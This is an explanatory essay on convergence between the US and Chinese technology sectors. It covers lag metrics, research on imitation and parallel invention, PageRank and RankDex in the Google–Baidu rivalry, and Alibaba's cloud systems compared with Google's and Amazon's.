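# How US and Chinese technology sectors have converged, and what that suggests for AI

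## What it means for two countries' technology sectors to converge

Since the 1990s, technology firms in the United States and China have repeatedly come to offer similar products. Baidu is China's counterpart to Google, Alibaba is its counterpart to Amazon, and Huawei and Xiaomi make phones that compete with the iPhone. The American product usually came first, though in short video the Chinese one did. This history is relevant to whether China will develop its own version of each AI advance, and how soon.

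Convergence is hard to define mostly because it depends on how soon one country matches the other. A Chinese version that arrives two months after the American one and one that arrives five years later would both count as convergence, but a firm or government planning around a lead would treat them very differently.

Two countries' technology sectors converge when their firms come to offer products of comparable function and quality. This can happen in quite different ways, with or without copying.

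One way two countries' technology sectors can converge is through parallel invention, in which two parties reach the same idea independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at nearly the same time, as Clancy recounts in *How common is independent discovery?* Secrecy and trade barriers do little to stop this kind of convergence, because neither side needs anything from the other.

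More often, a firm on one side is a fast follower, meaning it builds its own version of a product soon after seeing that another firm's version works. Alibaba competed with eBay in China from about 2002 with its own consumer marketplace, added payment methods that Chinese customers liked, and drove eBay out of the country within four years, according to a talk by the analyst Matt Sheehan reported by the East-West Center (2018). How far a fast follower trails depends on how quickly it notices the original and how hard the product is to build.

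A firm can also match the leader's product while still buying the parts that are hardest to make from the leader's country. A Chinese phone with an American processor may be as good as an American phone, but China cannot yet make that phone alone. Export controls, which require a government licence to supply listed goods, software or services to certain countries or firms, can then reopen a gap that seemed closed. A single company may copy an interface, invent its own payment system and run both on foreign chips.

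### Lag and capability gap

The lag is the time since the leading side first reached the level that the following side has now. Write A(s) for the leader's level at date s, on whatever scale one has chosen (a test score, say), and B(t) for the follower's level at the present date t. Then

L(t) = t − min{ s : A(s) ≥ B(t) }

The term after the minus sign is the earliest date when the leader was at least as good as the follower is today. The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the two sides' best systems on the same date, or A(t) − B(t).

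If the leader improves at a steady rate g, one quantity gives the other. The leader stood at the follower's present level L years ago and has gained g × L since, so

A(t) − B(t) = g × L(t)

A follower can lose ground in scores even while its lag in time stays the same. If the leader gains 10 points a year and the follower is nine months behind, the gap is 7.5 points. If the leader speeds up to a steady 20 points a year and the follower still trails by nine months, the gap is 15 points.

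If the leader improves at rate g and the follower at rate h, the gap between them grows by g − h each year, and the lag grows by 1 − h/g years. A follower that improves half as fast as the leader therefore falls another six months behind every year.

The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. To reach the leader's present level, the follower will need g × L/h, or twice the lag if it moves at half the leader's speed. The lag also depends on what is measured. Two phones may be months apart in their cameras and years apart in their processors, and estimates of the lag in AI likewise vary with the test.

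### How knowledge travels

Unless the two sides invent in parallel, the follower has to learn something from the leader. It can do so by several routes:

- Publications and open source. Researchers publish papers and programmers release code, and people in other countries read and reuse them.
- Inspecting a product on sale. A rival buys the product, uses it and takes it apart to work out its design, which engineers call reverse engineering.
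- People changing jobs. Engineers take with them what they learned at their last employer, including much that nobody wrote down.
- Suppliers and investors. A supplier can sell the same machines to both sides, and an investor who has watched a business succeed in one country can fund a similar one in another.
- Theft. An employee or a hacker takes a trade secret, meaning valuable information that a firm keeps confidential and that the law protects against theft.

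Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed firms in 130 American lines of business on how well seven methods, not including theft, worked for learning about a rival's technology, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, independent research and development scored highest at 5.0, followed by reverse engineering at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's researchers and reading publications or attending technical meetings each scored about 4.1, and conversations with the innovator's employees scored 3.6. For production processes, reverse engineering fell to 4.1, which makes sense because a rival can buy the product but not the factory.

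In the survey, a firm's own research ranked as the best way to learn about another firm's. One participant in the survey's trial stage explained that working out what a competitor had done could also help the firm's own research in other areas. A country that is behind therefore gains much more from access to the leader's papers and products if it has laboratories that can use them.

The survey scores for personal contact may understate its importance in some fields. Von Hippel (1988) observed in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised for anyone to have published it, so they have a strong incentive to ask other specialists, often at competing firms. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) studied inventors who moved across borders and found that their new country gained knowledge beyond what flowed to the firm that hired them.

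### How often two sides invent the same thing

China and the United States might have some technology in common even if they had no contact at all, because people sometimes invent the same thing independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), the classic evidence for this, lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The cases date from between 1420 and 1901 and were drawn from scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks, according to Kelly (2010). For example, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas argued that the electric railroad was bound to follow once the railroad and the electric motor existed.

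The sociologist Robert Merton took this further. He assembled 264 cases from 1600 to 1950 and proposed, in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They picked out 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They then counted how many had displaced the same predecessor. Breakthroughs did come in groups, which Li and colleagues take as support for Merton's central claim, although a few groups were far larger than his model, a Poisson distribution, would predict. The test is loose, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea.

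A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person cannot show how common such duplication is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy reviewed studies that measure duplication as a share of all the work examined. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on, from which Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one databank, independent teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

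Those rates are for ordinary ideas, but scientists crowd around problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins, for example, attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes, purely for illustration, that an important idea has a 10% chance each year of finding a second discoverer. The chance that it goes twenty years without one then drops to 12%. In AI, many laboratories can often see in advance which abilities would be valuable. Such advances are more likely to be invented in parallel than those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

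Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the inevitability of discoveries "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who made a discovery but seldom know how many others tried and failed. If too few capable people work on a problem, the discovery may not come for a long time. So a second country needs enough such people of its own.

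None of these lists or surveys was designed to compare rival states, but two historical periods can serve as rough experiments. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes an analysis of paper titles which found that the two camps' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians each developed whole fields that the other side barely knew. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that scientists there had done a great deal of work on such problems. Isolation therefore produced divergence, at least in pure science, where there are no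 products on sale from which the other side could learn what is possible.

### How fast rivals copy

For technologies that firms sell, the best-known figures come from the economist Edwin Mansfield. With Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, he collected data from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the cost and time needed to imitate 48 new products legally. *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield 1984) summarises the study, which they published in 1981. Imitation cost, on average, about 65% of what the innovator had spent, counting everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. It took about 70% of the innovator's time. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years, so patents slowed them less than most people assume.

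Mansfield's 70% figure counts time from when the imitator began its own work, so it is not the lag between the two launches. That lag also depends on when the imitator hears about the project. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail what a new one was and how it worked within about a year.

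On these averages, an imitator needs about 25 months to copy a product that took three years to develop. If it waits until the product is on sale, it trails by 25 months. If it starts as soon as it hears of the project, 12 to 18 months after the innovator committed to it, it trails by one to seven months. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from separate samples, and few firms will risk a large budget on a rumour, but it shows how lags of a few months can arise without theft.

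Other studies have measured longer delays. Levin and colleagues asked how long effective duplication takes. For a major patented product, the answer was one to three years in 64 of 129 industries and more than three years in another 48. For a typical unpatented product, it was less than a year in 85 of the 129. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced citations between American companies and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably overstate the delay, because a firm can use an idea well before anyone there publishes work that cites it.

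It is unclear how well this evidence applies to China and the United States. Mansfield studied firms in one country, under one legal system, that could hire each other's staff and buy the same equipment. Between hostile countries, visa rules and export controls can block both. Mansfield also found that American firms were warier of sending production processes abroad than products, because they thought processes were harder to control once abroad. Complexity alone can also protect a technology. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles were very expensive to copy even though patents gave them little protection.

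Other differences favour the follower. A government can pay for imitation that no private firm would find profitable, and a protected home market can give the imitator customers before its product is as good as the original. The number of capable imitators also matters. Levin's respondents thought that only three to five firms in a typical industry could duplicate a major innovation. Often, the averages will apply only if at least one of those firms is in the other country.

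### The two sectors since 1994

In the East-West Center's account, Sheehan divided the relationship into four phases. During "dependence" (about 1994 to 2001), people trained in American companies and universities went home to build China's first internet firms, and money and ideas flowed one way. "Copycat competition" followed from 2002 to 2014. During "segmentation and synergy" (2014 to 2017), the companies stayed apart, but the flow of people, money and ideas reached its highest point and now went in both directions. Bike sharing, for example, went from China to American cities. By 2018 he saw a "technology cold war", with Washington restricting Chinese investment and student visas. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had been an executive at Microsoft, Apple and Google, described the two countries as "parallel universes" in Axios' *The future of U.S.-China tech fiefdoms*. He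 expected each country's giants to keep their home customers and to divide much of the rest of the world between them, with few direct fights. Sheehan disagreed about the rest of the world, since he saw American and Chinese companies already competing in India, Brazil and Southeast Asia. Lee also said that Chinese firms had started by copying but that their technology was now often as good or better, citing WeChat's lead over WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. His phrase "parallel universes" describes the customers better than the engineers. Few Americans shop on Alibaba, but in the years just before he spoke, prominent American researchers had taken senior jobs at Chinese companies.

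## Google and Baidu in web search

Google and Baidu both began with the idea that a search engine can judge a web page by the links other people make to it. Larry Page, who co-founded Google in 1998, developed his version as a student at Stanford University. Robin Li, who co-founded Baidu in Beijing in 2000, developed his at a financial-information company in New Jersey. The two men invented it in parallel, but both were in the United States, and Li brought the technology to China when he went home.

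### Why keyword search failed

Most search engines of the mid-1990s ranked a page by how often the words of the query appeared in it, with extra weight for rare words. This method suited traditional databases, where someone had chosen each document for its content, but anyone could publish anything on the web. In *Hypertext document retrieval system and method*, the patent behind his search engine RankDex, Li (1999) gave the example of a page consisting of the phrase "Java tutorial" repeated a hundred times. An engine that counted words would rank that page above the real tutorial on the website of Sun, the company behind the Java programming language, because the real tutorial used the phrase much less often. Some site owners deliberately stuffed their pages with popular words. Keyword engines also missed pages that used a synonym, such as "attorney" for "lawyer".

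*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page's 1998 paper on the Google prototype, described obvious failures in existing search engines. One major engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a short insult and a picture. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in its first ten results when someone searched for its name. Bigger indexes made matters worse because they produced more matching pages, while people still looked only at the first few tens of results.

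Search engines could judge a page more reliably by the links to it than by its words, because a page's author controls its words but usually not what other sites say about it. Someone who links to a page has probably read it and thinks it is worth visiting.

### Three ways to use a link

The simplest method is to count the links that point to each page, much as scholars count citations. Page (2001), in *Method for node ranking in a linked database*, objected that this gives a link from an obscure page the same value as one from a famous page. In his method, PageRank, a page is important if important pages link to it:

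r(X) = α/N + (1 − α) × [ r(Y₁)/L(Y₁) + … + r(Yₙ)/L(Yₙ) ]

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are the pages that link to X, L(Y) is the number of links on page Y, and N is the number of pages on the web. Page pictured a surfer who clicks on links at random but, with probability α, jumps to any page on the web instead. The rank r(X) is the chance that the surfer is at X after a long time.

Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Counting links puts C first with two, and A and B tie with one each. For PageRank without random jumps (α = 0), the formula gives

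r(A) = r(C), r(B) = r(A)/2, r(C) = r(A)/2 + r(B)

Since the ranks must add up to 1, A gets 0.4, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.4. Only one page links to each of A and B, but A's link comes from C, an important page that links to nothing else, while B gets only half of A's importance because A also links to C. If the surfer jumps half the time, C ranks highest with 15/39, against 14/39 for A and 10/39 for B, because a link from an important page is then worth less. Millions of such equations are too many to solve by inspection, so the computer starts with equal ranks and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle, which takes about 100 rounds.

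Li and Rafsky (1997), in *Beyond Relevance Ranking*, treated the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it led to. RankDex compared the query with the text of every link pointing to a page and added up the similarities. Each link was therefore a vote, weighted by how well its words matched the query, regardless of how important the linking page was. A word counted for less if it appeared in links to many different pages.

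Suppose that in the three-page web, C's link to A reads "Java tutorial", B's link to C reads "Java news", and A's links to B and C read "holiday photos" and "home page". When a user searches for "Java tutorial", A scores 1 because C's link matches the query exactly. B's link shares only the word "Java" with the query. That word carries half weight because it also appears in the link to A, so the similarity between B's link and the query is 0.2.

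| Page | Links received | PageRank without random jumps | RankDex score for "Java tutorial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the user searched for "holiday photos" instead, RankDex would put B first. The link counts and PageRanks would not change, since neither depends on the query. PageRank measures how important a page is but not what it is about, so a search engine has to combine it with some way of matching words. Google matched link text, among other things. Brin and Page indexed the text of 259 million links in a crawl of 24 million pages. Google therefore used both PageRank and link text, whereas RankDex used only link text.

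Some evidence suggests that RankDex worked. In *Toward a Qualitative Search Engine*, Li (1998) sent ten popular queries to LookSmart, a service whose editors picked websites by hand, and checked how many of the 79 sites it returned also appeared in other engines' top tens. RankDex found 18. None of the four commercial engines (AltaVista, Excite, Infoseek and Lycos) found more than five, although they had each indexed 20–50 million pages and RankDex only 5.3 million. When Li re-ranked Excite's first 500 results by the links among them, its overlap with LookSmart rose to 15. Ten queries chosen by the inventor are a weak test, but the re-ranking is more convincing because it reordered the same pages. Li also saw that people could cheat his method by repeating a link many times, and he proposed counting it only once per website.

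### Who had the idea first

Li has the earlier documented date. The Google Patents record of *Hypertext document retrieval system and method* gives the international version of his application a priority date of 17 June 1996, the date of the earliest filing it relied on. Page filed a provisional application on 10 January 1997, and Li filed his American application 26 days later. Page knew about RankDex by January 1998, when he described it in his full application. But he is unlikely to have copied it, because he had already reported a working system that ranked four million pages in his provisional application, and his mathematics is quite different from Li's.

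Other people were working on similar ideas. Page's patent cites Massimo Marchiori of the University of Padua, who in 1997 published a method that scored a page partly by the pages it linked to. It also cites Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University, whose 1998 method looks for good sources on a subject and good lists of links to them, and uses each to find the other. Oliver McBryan's World Wide Web Worm, one of the first search engines, was already using link text in 1994.

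So at least four people found ways to rank pages by links within about two years. They were working on the same problem with much the same materials. Li compared his method to the Science Citation Index, and Page cited work from 1976 that used citations to measure the influence of physics journals. The case resembles that of the electric railroad, which Ogburn and Thomas thought was bound to be invented once its parts existed.

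That is weak evidence on whether anyone in China would have come up with link analysis independently. Li's patent lists him as a resident of Scotch Plains, New Jersey, and he and his co-author Larry Rafsky worked in nearby Livingston. China had hardly any web to search in 1996, so people there had little reason to work on the problem.

### How the idea reached Beijing

Li grew up in Shanxi province, earned his first degree at Peking University and moved to the United States in 1991 to study computer science at the University at Buffalo. He joined IDD Information Services, a division of Dow Jones, in 1994 and the search company Infoseek in 1997. IDD owned the RankDex patent, so he could take only his know-how with him. Von Hippel thought engineers seldom write down this kind of know-how.

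He and Eric Xu founded Baidu in January 2000 with $1.2 million from two American venture capital firms, and raised another $10 million that September, largely from American investors. In 2004 Google bought 2.6% of the company for $5 million, and sold the stake two years later for more than $60 million. Baidu listed its shares on Nasdaq in August 2005. Published research also helped, because Brin and Page had described the design of their engine in detail, and Google went on to publish papers about the computing systems behind it.

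At first Baidu supplied search to Chinese web portals. It opened its own search site to the public in 2001, about three years after Google's launch.

Google and Baidu both grew rich on a business model they copied from GoTo.com, a Californian firm later renamed Overture. In 1998, GoTo.com began letting advertisers bid for places in its search results and pay for each click. Baidu adopted this model in 2001. Google had sold text advertisements since 2000, but it charged by the number of times people saw them and only moved to bids per click in 2002, a few months after Baidu. Overture sued Google over its patent, and Google settled in 2004 by giving 2.7 million shares to Yahoo, which had bought Overture. A 1999 GoTo.com patent application on bidding is listed among the later documents that cite Li's RankDex patent.

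Google kept advertisements separate from ordinary results and favoured ads that people clicked on. Baidu mixed paid links with ordinary results, and for years the highest bidder could come first. In 2016 a student called Wei Zexi died of cancer after paying for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through Baidu. Regulators then ordered the company to limit and label its paid results, but according to a 2018 commentary in the state newspaper *China Daily*, they could still fill the first two pages.

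### Google's entry and exit

Google offered searches in Chinese from 2000, but its servers were outside China, so the authorities there could interfere with the traffic. They blocked the site for about two weeks in 2002. In January 2006 Andrew McLaughlin, a lawyer at Google, wrote that in China google.com seemed to be down about 10% of the time, Google News was never available, and image search worked only half the time. That month Google opened google.cn, a local site that left out results the government banned and told users when it had done so. Google put Kai-Fu Lee in charge of the Chinese business.

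On 12 January 2010 Google disclosed that it had detected "a highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China the month before. The security company McAfee named it Operation Aurora. The intruders used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, and Google said they had also attacked at least twenty other large companies. Google believed one of their main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, although they had got into only two accounts and had seen details such as subject lines but not the messages.

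Google also said that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, without saying what. The *New York Times* reported in April 2010 that they had taken source code for Gaia, the system that let people sign in to most of Google's services with a single password. According to the newspaper, the break-in started when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the intruders had also reached a database of American surveillance orders, which could have shown Beijing which of its agents the United States was watching. These accounts suggest espionage more than commercial copying. The theft also cannot explain Baidu's rise, since Baidu already led the Chinese market.

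Google announced in January 2010 that it would no longer censor its Chinese results. On 22 March it began sending visitors from google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept some engineers and advertising staff on the mainland. The Chinese authorities disrupted the Hong Kong site from the start and blocked Google's services almost completely from 2014. Google worked on Dragonfly, a new censored search engine for China, but dropped the project after it became public in 2018.

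### Why Baidu won

The usual explanation is that the government removed Baidu's strongest competitor, and market shares partly support this. Google told a congressional hearing in February 2006 that Baidu's share of the Chinese search market had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, years when access to Google was poor, while its own had fallen below 30%. After almost four years with a local site, Google was taking more than a third of Chinese search-advertising revenue, according to the Beijing research firm Analysys International. By the second quarter of 2010, just after the move to Hong Kong, Google's share had fallen to about 24% and Baidu's had risen to 70%. Some of that drop may have come from advertisers who feared that Google would lose its licence, but that fear also resulted from the dispute with the government.

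Even so, Baidu had about 58% of the revenue at the end of 2009, when Google could still operate legally from inside China. Baidu's Chinese rivals were also protected from Google, so that protection gave Baidu no advantage over them. In 2012 Qihoo 360, a security-software company, launched a search engine and made it the default in its popular browser. Two years later it had 29% of searches, compared with Baidu's 56%. And Microsoft's Bing, which does censor its results in China, is still available there.

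Baidu also suited Chinese users. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search engine has to work out where each word begins and ends, and Baidu told investors in 2005 that there were at least 38 ways of saying "I" in Chinese. Baidu added a search for music files in 2002 and discussion boards organised around search terms in 2003. The music search was very popular and led people to many pirated songs, which Google could not have offered without risking lawsuits in the United States. Third Way's *Clash of the Tech Titans*, a guide to Chinese technology companies from an American think tank, also points to Baidu's fit with the local language, culture and regulations. But it dates Baidu's success from after Google left, so it cannot show how much of that success came from local fit and how much from protection against competition.

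South Korea and Russia allow a better comparison because Google was free to compete in both. Naver led Google for years in South Korea, and Yandex did the same in Russia. A local company that starts early and knows the language can evidently win without a government blocking its rival.

Better search results are the weakest of the three explanations. Baidu's basic technique was as good as anyone's in 2000, but it kept its lead even though its paid rankings made the results worse. Qihoo's rapid growth suggests that many people use whichever engine comes with their browser. The same is true elsewhere. In 2024 an American judge found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

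Baidu would probably have led in China without help from the censors, but Google would have been a large second. Protection turned Baidu's lead into dominance, and probably also let it keep mixing advertisements with results for longer than it could have if users had been able to switch easily to Google.

### Search since the arrival of chatbots

Baidu never came close to Google outside China. Third Way put Google's share of searches worldwide at 91% and Baidu's at just over 1%. Baidu closed its Japanese search engine in 2015 after seven years.

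Baidu has since lost ground at home as well. Its online advertising revenue fell from a peak of 81.9 billion yuan in 2018 to 78.6 billion in 2024, although revenue from its other businesses, such as cloud computing, more than doubled over the same period. In the third quarter of 2025, its advertising revenue was 18% lower than a year earlier. Google's search advertising revenue rose 15% in the same quarter.

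One reason for the difference is that much of what Chinese people want to find is no longer on the open web. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, blocked Baidu's crawler as early as 2008. Articles on WeChat, videos on Douyin and product reviews on Xiaohongshu are inside apps that have their own search and often block outside search engines. Link analysis needs pages that anyone can read and link to, and such pages have been disappearing faster in China than in the United States.

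Chatbots put pressure on both companies, because a user who gets a direct answer may never look at a list of links. Both responded by adding AI-generated answers to their search results. Google's AI summaries had more than two billion users a month by mid-2025. In July 2025, 64% of Baidu's mobile results pages included AI-generated material, some of it from Baidu's own language models. Google was already selling advertisements alongside its summaries, but Baidu had barely started to, which explains part of Baidu's lost revenue. By October 2026, Baidu's share of the Chinese search-engine market had fallen to 46%, and its closest competitor was the American search engine Bing, with 21%.

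## Amazon, Google and Alibaba in cloud computing

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet. Customers pay for processors by the hour and storage by the gigabyte, and often for databases and other software that the provider runs for them. Amazon opened the modern market in 2006. It began selling file storage (S3) in March and renting virtual servers (EC2) in August, at 10 cents an hour. Alibaba began renting virtual servers in July 2011. Google entered later than Amazon, but its research papers gave American and Chinese engineers a design for running one job on thousands of machines.

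### Making thousands of machines act as one

If each server fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 5,000 has four or five failures a day. Google bought cheap machines anyway and wrote software that kept working when some of them failed. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) describes how the company stored data on these machines. The system splits each file into 64-megabyte chunks and keeps three copies of each chunk on different machines. A computer called the master records where the copies are. To read a file, a program gets its location from the master, then fetches the data directly from a machine that has it. If a machine stops responding to the master's regular messages, the system makes new copies of its chunks elsewhere.

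A single master can manage all this because it handles only the records, not the data. It needs less than 64 bytes for each chunk, so the records for 300 terabytes, about what Google's largest clusters held at the time, fit in 300 megabytes of memory.

*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) showed how to compute on such a cluster. The programmer writes only two short functions. To count the words in a billion web pages, the "map" function goes through each page and outputs every word with the number 1, and the "reduce" function adds up the numbers for each word. The software splits the pages among the machines, sends all the entries for the same word to the same machine, and reassigns tasks from machines that fail. Near the end of a job, it also starts second copies of the unfinished tasks, because one bad disk can delay the whole job. Without these copies, one of Google's test jobs took 44%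 longer. *Bigtable* (Chang, Wallach and colleagues, 2006) described a database that could spread petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of data over thousands of ordinary servers.

### From Google's papers to Hadoop

Google published the designs but not the code. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, two programmers who were building an open-source search engine, wrote their own version of the file system in 2004 and of MapReduce in 2005. Yahoo hired Cutting in 2006 and assigned a team to the project, by then called Hadoop. MIT's *GFS FAQ*, a set of course notes, points out that Hadoop's file system retains much of the design of Google's.

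Hadoop was free, and by the end of the decade Baidu, Alibaba and much of Silicon Valley were running it. Amazon rented it out as a service from 2009. Publications scored only moderately in the survey by Levin and colleagues, but Google's papers were probably more useful than most because they covered finished systems, explained each choice and described what had gone wrong. The systems also ran on ordinary hardware, so a reader could build the same thing without a special factory.

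Alibaba started writing its own system, Apsara, in 2009. Wang Jian, who had joined from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing the year before, led the work. Alibaba's shopping sites depended on expensive IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, and the cost rose with traffic. Hadoop could analyse the sites' data, but Alibaba also wanted to rent out virtual servers, which Hadoop was not built to do.

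Scale was another reason. In *Fuxi*, a 2014 paper on Apsara's scheduler, Zhang, Li and colleagues criticised early Hadoop for leaving every decision to a single master, and noted that Yahoo did not run Hadoop on clusters of more than 4,000 machines. They wrote this five years after Alibaba's decision, so it may be partly hindsight. Alibaba kept running a large Hadoop cluster alongside Apsara for years.

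### How Apsara works

Apsara's storage layer, Pangu, closely resembles Google's design. In both, some servers record where each piece of a file is, and others hold the pieces. Alibaba Cloud compares the arrangement to Hadoop's file system. Google's file system used 64-megabyte chunks, and according to Zhang (2024), Alibaba's first cloud disk service, released in 2012, divided each customer's virtual disk into chunks of the same size.

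Later versions of Pangu had to depart from Google's design. Google built its file system to move data in bulk, with little concern for how long a single request took, but a company that runs its website on a rented disk needs fast responses. *More Than Capacity* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) explains how Alibaba rebuilt Pangu around solid-state drives and faster networks so that it could respond in around 100 microseconds.

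The scheduler, Fuxi, decides which job runs on which machine:

1. A user submits a job to FuxiMaster, the central scheduler.
2. FuxiMaster finds a machine with room and starts an "application master" there, a program that manages this one job.
3. The application master works out how much processing power and memory the job needs and which machines it would prefer, usually those that already hold its data. It sends FuxiMaster a single request.
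4. FuxiMaster grants whatever is free and puts the rest of the request in a queue.
5. The application master sends work to the machines it now has. On each of them a program called FuxiAgent starts the work, watches it and restarts it after a crash.
6. When the work is done, the application master hands the machines back.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a job requests ten units, each with one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory. FuxiMaster finds room for eight and queues the other two. Another job then releases two cores and 5 gigabytes on one machine. FuxiMaster checks only the jobs waiting for space there and gives the first job its last two units, which need two cores and 4 gigabytes. It does this without a second request from the job and without replanning the whole cluster. In a test with 1,000 jobs running at once, FuxiMaster handled each request in 0.88 milliseconds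 on average.

Fuxi also starts second copies of slow tasks, as MapReduce did, but it handles the loss of its master better. Google's 2004 software abandoned the job if the master failed. Fuxi keeps a spare FuxiMaster, which can take over with very few saved records because the other machines report what they are running. On a cluster of 300 servers, Zhang and colleagues made 5% of the machines fail or slow down, and a job that normally took 1,437 seconds took 1,662. Shutting down FuxiMaster as well added only 13 seconds.

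### Two estimates of the lag

Alibaba began renting out virtual servers about five years after Amazon did. Amazon introduced cloud disks in 2008, and Alibaba followed about four years later, in 2012.

GraySort, the best-known public benchmark, measures how fast a system can sort at least 100 terabytes of data. The test is demanding because almost every machine has to exchange data with every other. In 2013 Alibaba sorted 100 terabytes in 2,538 seconds on a cluster of 5,000 servers, a rate 66% higher than Yahoo's record from the same year. Sort Benchmark, the committee that keeps the records, does not list Alibaba's run among its winners, but Chinese companies set official records in each of the next three years.

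| Year | Entrant | Terabytes per minute | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Yahoo, with Hadoop | 0.58 | 3,452 |
| 2013 | Yahoo, with Hadoop | 1.42 | 2,100 |
| 2013 | Alibaba (not an official record) | 2.36 | 5,000 |
| 2014 | Databricks | 4.27 | 207 |
| 2014 | Baidu (category for specialised programs) | 8.38 | 982 |
| 2015 | Alibaba | 15.9 | 3,377 |
| 2016 | Tencent | 44.8 | 512 |

On these figures, Alibaba was level with the best American entrants to a public sorting contest by 2013, but in 2015 it was still at least four years behind Google, which is missing from the table. Google (2008) had sorted a petabyte of data in six hours and two minutes on 4,000 computers. Alibaba matched that time about five years later, with 2,800 machines. By then Google was far ahead again, because *Sorting Petabytes with MapReduce* (Czajkowski, Dvorský and colleagues, 2011) had reported sorting a petabyte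 in 33 minutes on 8,000 computers. That is about 30 terabytes a minute, almost twice the rate of Alibaba's 2015 record.

The service dates and the public records differ because a launch date shows only when a follower started. A late starter can improve quickly if others have already published solutions to the early problems. Alibaba could also buy the same Intel processors as its American competitors.

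The records also depend on how many machines an entrant uses and how good they are. Yahoo's servers in 2013 each sorted about 40% more data per minute than Alibaba's. Databricks (2014), a Californian start-up, beat Yahoo's time with a tenth as many machines, all rented from Amazon. insideHPC's *Tencent Cloud Joins IBM and Mellanox to Break Data Sorting World Records* (2016) reported that Tencent set its record with IBM processors and network equipment from the Israeli-American firm Mellanox, and that both companies worked with it on the project. Amazon's customers were also paying for databases, security tools and support, which sorting tests don't cover.

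By this time knowledge was also flowing from China to the United States. In 2016 engineers from Nanjing University, Alibaba and Databricks set a record for the cheapest sort of 100 terabytes, using American-led open-source software on Alibaba's cloud. The sort cost $144, compared with $451 for the previous record, set by the University of California, San Diego, according to Apache Spark's *Spark wins CloudSort Benchmark as the most efficient engine*. Alibaba has also continued to publish its designs, as Google did. *FuxiShuffle* (2026) describes how Alibaba now moves data between machines during a job.

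### Where convergence stopped

Alibaba's cloud business is still much smaller than Amazon's and much less profitable. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had revenue of $33.0 billion and an operating profit of $11.4 billion, or 35% of revenue. Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of 39.8 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) and a profit of 3.6 billion yuan, or 9%. These figures understate the gap, because Alibaba's profit excludes costs such as shares given to employees, and its revenue includes sales to its own shopping businesses.

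AWS first had a quarter that large in the spring of 2018, so Alibaba was more than seven years behind by revenue. But the ratio of Amazon's cloud revenue to Alibaba's has narrowed. When Alibaba took the sorting record in 2015, its cloud revenue was $102 million a quarter, according to *AliCloud Beats World In Computing Speed Trials*, a report from Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. Amazon's was about twenty times Alibaba's then and six times Alibaba's ten years later.

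The two home markets differ in much the same way. The research firm Omdia put spending on cloud infrastructure in mainland China at $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 13% of the world total. Investment plans suggest the gap in capacity will grow. Amazon said in February 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in AWS. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, although it later said it might spend more. Alibaba is also constrained by American export controls, which limit the AI chips that Chinese data centres can buy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how some Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, partly for this reason.

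Much of the difference in profit comes from software. Customers renting plain servers compare prices, whereas companies that run their accounts or sales on a particular program seldom switch. Gartner, another research firm, expected subscriptions to online software to make up about 41% of the world's spending on public clouds in 2025. In China they made up 13% in 2023, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The two organisations may define the categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

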